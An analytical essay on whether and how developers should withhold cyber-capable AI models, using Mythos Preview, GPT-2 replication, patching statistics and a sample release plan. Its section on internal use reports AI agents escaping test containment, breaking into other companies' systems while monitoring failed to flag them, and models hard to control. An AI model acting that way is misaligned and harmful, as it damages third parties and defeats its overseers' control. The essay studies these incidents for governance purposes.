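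Commey chose the ranges to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Continued control came out best 32% of the time with wider ranges and 8% with narrower ones. Still, each of the four policies came out best in some cases, so a developer cannot decide what to do with a particular model based only on the general claim that withholding gives defenders time.

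The two papers also differ on how a developer's self-interest affects when it releases a model. Landolt and colleagues expect a developer to release too soon, because waiting costs it sales while the public gets much of the benefit. Commey thinks a developer might also withhold a model for too long, since exclusive access can keep customers dependent on the developer and protect its revenue. A developer that charges its selected partners high prices has less to lose from waiting than Landolt and colleagues assume.

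### The chance that defenders finish in time

Suppose a developer gives a model to selected defenders and announces that the public will get it in three months. The head start is useful only if the defenders finish putting their protection in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Commey derives the chance of this from three quantities. The defenders complete their work at a rate μ, attackers find substitutes at a rate λ, and the window lasts for a time τ:

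Chance of success = μ/(μ+λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that the defenders would finish before the attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

If defenders need three months on average, μ is 4 a year. With λ still at 0.95, the first part is 4/4.95, or about 81%. With a window of a quarter of a year, the second part is 1 − e^(−1.2375), or about 71%. Multiplying the two parts gives 57%.

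Defenders fail in the other 43% of cases. In about 14% of all cases, attackers find a substitute first. In the remaining 29%, neither side has finished when the window closes, and the public release gives attackers the model while the defenders are still working. A longer window would reduce this second kind of failure but could not raise the chance of success above 81%.

| Average time defenders need | Average time attackers need | Window | Chance that defenders finish first |
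|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.6 months | 3 months | 57% |
| 3 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 74% |
| 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 43% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 3 months | 42% |
| 12 months | 12.6 months | 3 months | 20% |

The fourth row uses the defenders' speed from Commey's main example. With a short window, the defenders' speed matters more than the attackers'. Making the attackers four times faster lowers the chance from 57% to 43%, while making the defenders four times slower lowers it to 20%.

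The formula describes one typical defender, so 57% is not the share of the world's software that will be safe. It leaves out leaks from the selected partners. It also assumes that each side's chance of finishing in a given week stays the same however long it has been trying, and that the two sides progress independently. In reality, a rival developer may publish a comparable model, giving attackers everywhere a substitute at the same time.

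Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured, including how long attackers take to find a substitute for the withheld model and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. The histories of GPT-2 and Mythos Preview give rough figures for these two times.

### How soon others rebuilt GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released the full model in November. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a model of the same size by early June. Leahy had never used this type of model before and spent about 200 hours on the work, mostly in April and May, according to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019). Google provided the expensive computing for free through a research programme, and Leahy spent €600 to €800. Leahy had to guess at parts of OpenAI's method, so the copy may not have been as good as the original.

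Leahy planned to publish the rebuilt model on 1 July unless someone offered a convincing reason not to. Solaiman and colleagues report that Leahy decided against it after discussions with other researchers. A delay can therefore last longer than it takes to rebuild a model, if the people who rebuild it agree to keep it private. One can reasonably hope for this from students and companies, but not from criminals.

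The first public copy of the withheld GPT-2 model came out in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that training their version would cost about $50,000 in rented computing. The two master's students who built it had no experience with language models, and it scored about as well as GPT-2 on most standard tests. The model was easier to rebuild because they could adapt the published code of Grover, the University of Washington's fake-news model, and use a text-processing component that OpenAI had released with its small models.

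One person had a private copy of GPT-2 in under four months, and anybody could download a public copy in about six, while OpenAI waited nearly nine to release the full model. According to OpenAI, Nvidia had trained a much larger model of the same kind by August. By November, other groups had released language models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule anyway to show the field a complete staged release. That example may have been worth setting, but the last three months of delay can have prevented very little misuse, because even people with no technical skill could use the Brown students' copy through a web page.

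GPT-2 was cheap to rebuild by 2026 standards. Very few students could train a model like Mythos Preview, so the important question for that model is how quickly other large developers caught up.

### How soon rivals matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In late June, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, CNN) reported that OpenAI and the US administration considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Mythos. The claim came from one unnamed person, not a published test. If it is right, OpenAI had a comparable model within about eleven weeks, and the public could use it from 9 July, three months after Anthropic's announcement.

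A rival's model does not necessarily give attackers a substitute for a withheld one. OpenAI controls GPT-5.6 because it hosts the model, whereas attackers can remove the safeguards from open weights. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

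If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, attackers could have downloaded a comparable model between early August and early November. This estimate is rough because the institute's longer tests covered only a few simulated networks. Price was not much of an obstacle. At advertised rates, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures exclude the attacker's labour, and the models did not necessarily perform equally well.

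Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, eleven days after announcing the model, but recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. A government or a large criminal group could probably obtain those, but a small hospital would have to pay somebody else to host the model. Commey worries about this difference between attackers and defenders.

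An average wait of four to seven months would put λ between about 1.7 and 3, well above the 0.95 in the worked example. If defenders need three months and have a three-month window, their chance of success falls from 57% to between 47% and 53%. Commey warns against treating the lag between releases as the time attackers need, since they may steal a model sooner or take months to learn to use one. The online forum members who gained access to Mythos Preview without permission did so on the day Anthropic announced it.

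On this evidence, the delay was real but short. If a developer withholds a model today, attackers will probably have something similar in a few months, which would be enough time if defenders could finish their work by then.

### How fast maintainers fixed the flaws

Anthropic's public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software allows a comparison over more than five months.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
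|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

According to Anthropic's figures, the share of flaws that had been patched doubled from May to November, but the number still unpatched tripled. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week.

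In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. This is hard to reconcile with the table unless the average covers only flaws already patched. Such an average would leave out flaws still waiting for a patch, making maintainers look faster than they are.

This difference greatly changes the result of Commey's formula. If defenders needed two weeks, a three-month window would succeed 96% of the time, with the attackers' rate still at 0.95. But in the five months covered by the table, maintainers patched the waiting flaws at a rate of only about 0.4 a year, or an average wait of two and a half years, which lowers the chance of success to about 8%. Neither figure includes the time users take to install a patch. Two weeks for the patch and nine for installation would total eleven weeks, close to the three months in the worked example, so 57%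 is a fair estimate only for flaws that maintainers deal with promptly.

The 8% estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the count misses some unannounced patches and gives every flaw equal weight, although maintainers are likely to fix the most dangerous ones first. Correcting for both would raise the estimate, but only a very large number of unknown patches would bring it anywhere near 57%.

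Outsiders have trouble checking the figures. In June the security firm VulnCheck found that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws, although the company had said that 88 had public advisories. The ledger also lacked the one catalogued flaw that Anthropic had named when it launched Project Glasswing. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched, found "something fishy about the data", and objected to having to trust the company. Delays in updating the web page might explain some of the gaps in the ledger. The best public evidence on whether the head start worked still comes from Anthropic, which chose to give defenders that head start.

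Companies that fix their own code have patched flaws much faster than volunteers. Mozilla patched its 271 Firefox flaws before the public had access to a model of this class. Anthropic says that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, roughly thirty times the rate for the open-source flaws in the table. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to companies being able to order their own engineers to fix a flaw, while an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer to read a stranger's report and agree with it.

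Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. In May, Anthropic had confirmed another 827 serious flaws that it had not yet reported. Giving Mythos Preview to more people who look for flaws would have added to both the flaws waiting to be reported and the reports waiting for patches. This fits the finding by Landolt and colleagues that writing and testing patches matter most to the outcome. Paying maintainers, or sending them a tested patch with each report, might therefore protect more users than withholding the model for several extra months.

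Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues' game assumes that users take about that long to install a patch, so they would only just have finished installing one released on the day of the announcement. The head start was long enough for Mozilla, but it had barely begun for most of the volunteers.

A longer head start would not necessarily have made those volunteers faster either. Arora and colleagues favoured a deadline because it makes a reluctant vendor hurry, an effect that neither of the 2026 papers includes. A software company that knows when attackers will get a powerful model can move engineers from other work to prepare, but a volunteer with a few free hours a week has no staff to reassign.

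## What ethical standards and a release plan should contain

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it did not say how well its safeguards would have to work before the public could use such a model. A developer that withholds a model to give defenders time could state at the start its conditions for release, who gets early access, and when it will review the decision. What it should promise depends on what it owes the people affected, which researchers have studied since GPT-2.

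### Early proposals

The Partnership on AI brings together technology companies, academics and civil-society groups. After GPT-2, it held two years of meetings on how to publish AI research responsibly and found little agreement. Some researchers did not feel responsible for the consequences of their work, while others did but did not know what to do. The Partnership's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) still made six recommendations. Researchers should report the purpose, likely consequences and computing needs of their work, and make it normal to discuss harm. Research leaders should review consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who spot problems. Conferences and journals should ask peer reviewers to consider consequences and set up a separate review for risky papers.

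These recommendations concern papers more than finished models. The Partnership on AI's guidance on release strategies is more relevant to withholding models. The organisation warns there that a company could adopt an overly restrictive policy to protect its intellectual property and present this as social responsibility. It also notes that incentives can instead favour release, since researchers need publications and companies want to be first to market.

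In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked at how biologists, nuclear researchers and security researchers handle dangerous information. They recommended that each AI company set up a review board with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams, and have researchers fill in a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before a major release. They acknowledged that board members might fear retaliation for opposing a release their bosses want, and that researchers might treat the questionnaire as a formality.

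### Weighing harm against benefit

Wasil and colleagues point out that a developer can release a model later but cannot take back one it has already released. This is a good reason for caution with open weights. The argument is weaker for a hosted model, which the developer can switch off, and it leaves out the harm delay can do. If attackers get into a hospital's network through a flaw that the withheld model would have found, releasing the model afterwards does not undo the attack. The Partnership on AI suggests a useful exercise in which researchers imagine regretting, a year later, that they published, and then imagine regretting that they did not.

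*Responsible Disclosure in the Age of Generative AI*, a paper from October 2025, proposes a "Disclosure Decision Matrix" for rating a model on how severe the harm could be, how easily someone could cause it, whether protections exist, and how much the public gains from openness. Depending on the ratings, the recommendation is full release, staged or controlled release, or a temporary restriction until safeguards mature. The matrix is untested, and two careful people could rate the same model differently. With Mythos Preview, for example, they might disagree about whether patches for individual flaws count as protection. The matrix is probably more useful as a list of judgements that a developer should explain than as a way of making the decision.

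In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose narrowing access as a model becomes more capable, more autonomous and more able to cause serious harm. Their three tiers are for learning, research and development, and frontier systems, which only vetted organisations could use. A model goes into the highest tier that any single measure indicates, so a harmless purpose cannot make up for a dangerous capability. It may go one tier higher until the developer provides evidence that its safeguards work. Developers now make these judgements themselves, but Toh and Jain would prefer an independent body to certify them.

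### Choosing who gets early access

A developer that limits access also decides who gets protection first. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, wants the rules for early access to be as public as vulnerability disclosure policies are now. It would base eligibility on risk, giving priority to organisations whose disruption would threaten national security, the economy or public safety.

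Practice has been less open. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* complains that roughly 100 organisations have access under the US government's process, although nobody has published criteria for choosing them. It expects researchers, smaller firms and civil-society groups to have no standing to negotiate. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* accepts that Project Glasswing's large technology partners could protect the many people who use their products. But federal agencies and critical infrastructure operators seemed less involved, and developers choose partners without the government's classified knowledge of threats.

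Access to a model alone may not help much. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. A small water company with no security engineer gets little from a model that lists flaws. A fair plan would therefore offer such organisations engineers or money as well as access.

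The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* raises the more basic objection that the current focus on restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and draws resources away from strengthening defences. It accepts, however, that keeping out malicious actors may be part of the solution. A developer could partly answer the objection by publishing how much it spends on repairs alongside its list of partners.

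### Evidence, money and a voice for those at risk

According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some regulations require developers to explain why they decided to deploy a model. Developers should also explain decisions to withhold a model, because these affect outsiders too. Tech Policy Press similarly asks the US government to explain in writing the evidence, reasoning and standard behind any restriction it places on a model, and to provide a way to have the restriction lifted and a right of appeal.

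Being honest about evidence takes more than avoiding false statements. A developer that is close to one of its own thresholds should publish its estimate, rather than say only that it is below the threshold, as Anthropic did in its public Risk Report in August. A developer should also say which results it measured itself, which an outsider has checked and which are guesses. It should state test conditions next to the result. Anthropic disclosed only in a footnote that its Firefox test lacked a sandbox.

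Developers should declare what they stand to gain, which Commey explains depends on their business. A company that sells hosted access profits from keeping control of its model, whereas a platform company may gain by giving a model away if the model becomes the industry standard or undercuts a competitor. In both cases, other people may bear the harm. Commey would assess the developer's profits separately from the security benefits. This seems better than the board that Wasil and colleagues propose, which would consider catastrophic risks and corporate interests together. If a company records the two assessments separately, an auditor can check whether its safety advice changed after it considered profits.

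People who bear the risk should have a say before the decision. The Partnership on AI tells researchers to consider consulting affected communities. It also suggested a pool of advisers, some of them representatives of those communities, who would sign confidentiality agreements and help with difficult cases. For a model that finds software flaws, the volunteers who maintain open-source programs are an obvious choice. If Anthropic had consulted a few of them before launching Project Glasswing, it might have foreseen that they could not keep up with its reports. The developer should at least answer objections in writing, but objectors should not have a veto, because one of them could then block every release.

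### What a release memorandum should contain

A release plan turns these standards into promises that outsiders can check. Commey says a memorandum for such a decision should state:

- the period over which the developer is judging the decision
- the groups it affects
- each group's chance of having the capability with and without a release
- the evidence on how well each group can turn access into attacks or protection
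- what would reopen the decision

The choice of period can change the apparent result. The table uses Commey's illustrative rates to show how much an immediate release would raise each group's chance of having the capability by the end of the period. For example, release would raise sophisticated attackers' chance after one year from 61% to 100%, an increase of 39 percentage points.

| Period | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders without early access | Opportunistic attackers |
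|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 79 points | 84 points | 100 points |
| 1 year | 39 points | 50 points | 100 points |
| 2 years | 15 points | 25 points | 100 points |

The last column assumes that opportunistic attackers never find a substitute. Over three months, withholding keeps the capability from most people in every group, including most defenders. Over two years, it mainly stops opportunistic attackers. A developer should choose the period before seeing these figures, because choosing it afterwards could make withholding look much more or much less effective.

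These percentages do not measure how useful the model is to each group. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use from the model. After a year, release would add slightly more to the attackers' expected capability than to the defenders', even though the attackers are more likely to have a substitute already. The memorandum therefore has to give evidence of usefulness as well as access. Usefulness will often be the hardest part to show, because a developer cannot tell from a test score how many patches a hospital will install.

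Commey thinks four events should reopen the release decision: a foreign company publishes new open weights, running costs fall sharply, people remove a model's safeguards, or someone fails to deliver promised protections. This review should happen before the next generation of models arrives. For example, a developer still withholding a model similar to Kimi K3 should have reconsidered when Moonshot published its weights in July 2026.

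Commey would also tie early access to results such as tested patches, protected systems and support for organisations that could not otherwise deliver a fix. Under another proposal, developers could give identified incident responders special access in an emergency, for a single case and in an isolated workspace with tamper-evident records. This might have helped Hugging Face's staff when commercial models refused to read their attack records.

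### Deciding what ends the delay

The Partnership on AI describes five ways to time a release. Each has a weakness that a plan should allow for.

| Type of release | What ends the delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | The developer is satisfied that protections are in place | The developer may never be satisfied |
| Staged | Less capable versions have not caused serious harm | They may not reveal the dangers of the full model |
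| Evented | Something happens outside the developer, such as a rival's similar release | It may never happen, or people may disagree about whether it has |
| Timed | A date announced in advance arrives | Defenders may not be ready |
| Periodic evaluation | The developer decides to release at a scheduled review | The developer can keep renewing the delay |

It would probably work best for the developer to announce a decision date and the conditions for release on that date, and to agree that extending the delay more than once requires an outsider's consent. Without a date, the developer could keep the model from the public indefinitely, especially if the conditions depend on volunteers writing patches. The conditions are still needed because the developer could otherwise release a model whose safeguards do not work.

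### Models that the public may never get

A plan may also end in a decision never to release the model. The Disclosure Decision Matrix offers only temporary restriction, which assumes that safeguards will eventually mature. Nobody can guarantee that for, say, a model that is very good at designing pathogens. Toh and Jain argue for a safety limit beyond which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the rules on access.

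The developer would still owe the public an explanation. For dangerous research findings, Wasil and colleagues suggest "responsive release". Scientists write up a finding, timestamp it and store it in an encrypted private repository, with a short "security statement" explaining why they did not publish. If another team publishes something similar, the scientists release their paper and the statement. If nobody does so within a set time, they may publish anyway. Robert Hooke did something similar when he first published his law of springs as an anagram so that he could later prove he had discovered it.

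A developer could do the same with the evidence about a withheld model, publishing a hash of its test results and reasons on the day it decides to withhold the model, and the full text once other companies have comparable models. Readers could then check that the developer had not invented its reasons afterwards, while the model stayed private. Someone would have to judge when another model was similar enough, and an outside assessor would be better placed to do so than the developer, which might prefer to keep an embarrassing document secret.

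A developer that withholds a model should immediately disclose that the model exists, roughly what it can do, why it will not be released and which outsiders have checked these claims. The developer should also say whether it has deleted the model or kept it and, if it has kept it, who uses it and for what. Deleting every copy removes the risk of theft, although the developer still knows how to build another. Even a decision that the developer calls permanent needs a review date, because withholding protects far fewer people once attackers can download an equivalent model.

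### Use inside the company

A company may use a model every day without ever releasing it to the public. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. Mills's sources, more than two dozen in all, said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People at both companies have also discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

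Readers cannot tell how many employees share these fears, but Anthropic accepted the main point about internal use. It told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Companies also benefit from models they withhold. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A developer's declaration of commercial interests should therefore cover what it gains from using the model internally.

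Internal models may have fewer protections than public ones. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warned that models inside AI companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but did not say which.

The companies' own accounts support the concern. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

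Developers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards in a test, because a filter that blocks every hacking attempt would hide how well the model hacks. The test environment then has to contain the model without the filter, and in these cases it did not. In a release plan, the developer should state which safeguards it will turn off, why, and what will stop the model from reaching other people's computers.

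In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that governance of developers' internal use of AI models appeared to be absent. Laws in California and New York now address it, but developers still have a lot of discretion over what to report. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) explains why internal use matters. Internal models and the staff who use them can often reach the company's code, training systems and security controls. The models are usually more capable than public ones, and staff may use versions without the usual filters. A model that is never released also misses the outside testing and public scrutiny that come with a launch.

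Delaney and colleagues recommend a risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model. The report should examine the means, motive and opportunity for harm, both by the model acting on its own and by employees or contractors. For a model that finds software flaws, evidence about means would include how well it can attack a network. Evidence about motive could come from "honeypot" tests, which give the model a chance to misbehave when it seems nobody is watching. Opportunity depends on which systems the model can reach and how closely people monitor it. The company should send details of its protections against insiders to regulators in confidence, because a public version could help a dishonest employee get around them.

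Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, pick out four facts that they think companies could disclose at little cost or risk:

- what worrying behaviour the company watches for, and how it would respond
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards the company uses
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

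Charnock and colleagues recommend a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly, with a public summary and fuller details for regulators or trusted assessors. They acknowledge that a company can understate a risk in its reports if nobody outside can check. They point out that METR has examined the strongest models in internal use at four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), so outside checks are possible before a public launch.

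A release plan should begin on the day staff get access to the model. For Mythos Preview, a plan that started with the announcement would not have covered the first six weeks of use.

### A sample release plan

Suppose a developer called Fernhill has trained Plover, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. Fernhill publishes this plan on 25 January 2027, a week before its staff start using the model. The company, the model and all the figures are invented.

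| Item | Fernhill's commitment |
|---|---|
| Reason for withholding | Plover built working attacks for 40 of 100 known flaws, against 3 for our public model. Our filters blocked 82% of harmful requests. No outsider has checked these results yet. |
| Period and groups | We judge this decision over 12 months. We will publish estimates of access, with and without release, for governments, criminal groups, opportunistic attackers, software companies, volunteer maintainers and hospitals. |
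| Staff use | From 1 February, 40 named employees may use Plover on an isolated network. We log every session, and an expert reviews any change Plover makes to our training systems. We report on internal use every 90 days. |
| Early access | On 1 March, 30 makers of widely used software get access. On 1 April, 100 hospitals, utilities and open-source projects and 10 university teams join them. We publish the criteria, answer appeals within 14 days and pay engineers to help projects that cannot write their own patches. |
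| Emergency access | Verified incident responders can apply at any time for access limited to one case. We reply within 24 hours. |
| Assessor | An outside organisation starts a limited audit (AAL-1) on 1 February and publishes its findings by 15 May. We may remove dangerous details, which it will mark, but cannot change its conclusions. |
| Commercial interests | Early users pay only our running costs. We have enough computing power for a public launch and expect it to earn $20 million in its first year. |
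| People at risk | Two open-source maintainers, a hospital security manager and a patients' representative review this plan and any changes. We publish our answers to their objections. |
| Release conditions | On 1 July, we open hosted access to the public if the assessor has found no general way around our filters, we have closed every known route to unauthorised access, and software makers had patched 90% of the critical flaws we reported in March by 29 April. We will not publish the weights. |
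| If we miss a condition | We may extend the delay once, to 1 October. A longer delay requires the assessor's written agreement that it would still help defenders. Without that agreement, we either release Plover or announce that we do not intend to, with our reasons, what we will do with the model and a yearly review date. |
| Review trigger | We review the plan within 14 days if someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, the cost of running one halves, anyone uses Plover without permission, Plover acts outside its authorised tasks, or we break a commitment in this plan. |

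The patching deadline of 29 April leaves users nine weeks to install the patches before the public can use Plover.

Suppose a foreign company publishes the weights of a comparable model on 10 May. Fernhill has until 24 May to review its plan. Criminal groups with enough computing power no longer need Plover, while most small hospitals still cannot run the foreign model. Fernhill could give every verified hospital security team access to Plover immediately. It could keep the public release date of 1 July, because many opportunistic attackers cannot run the foreign model either.
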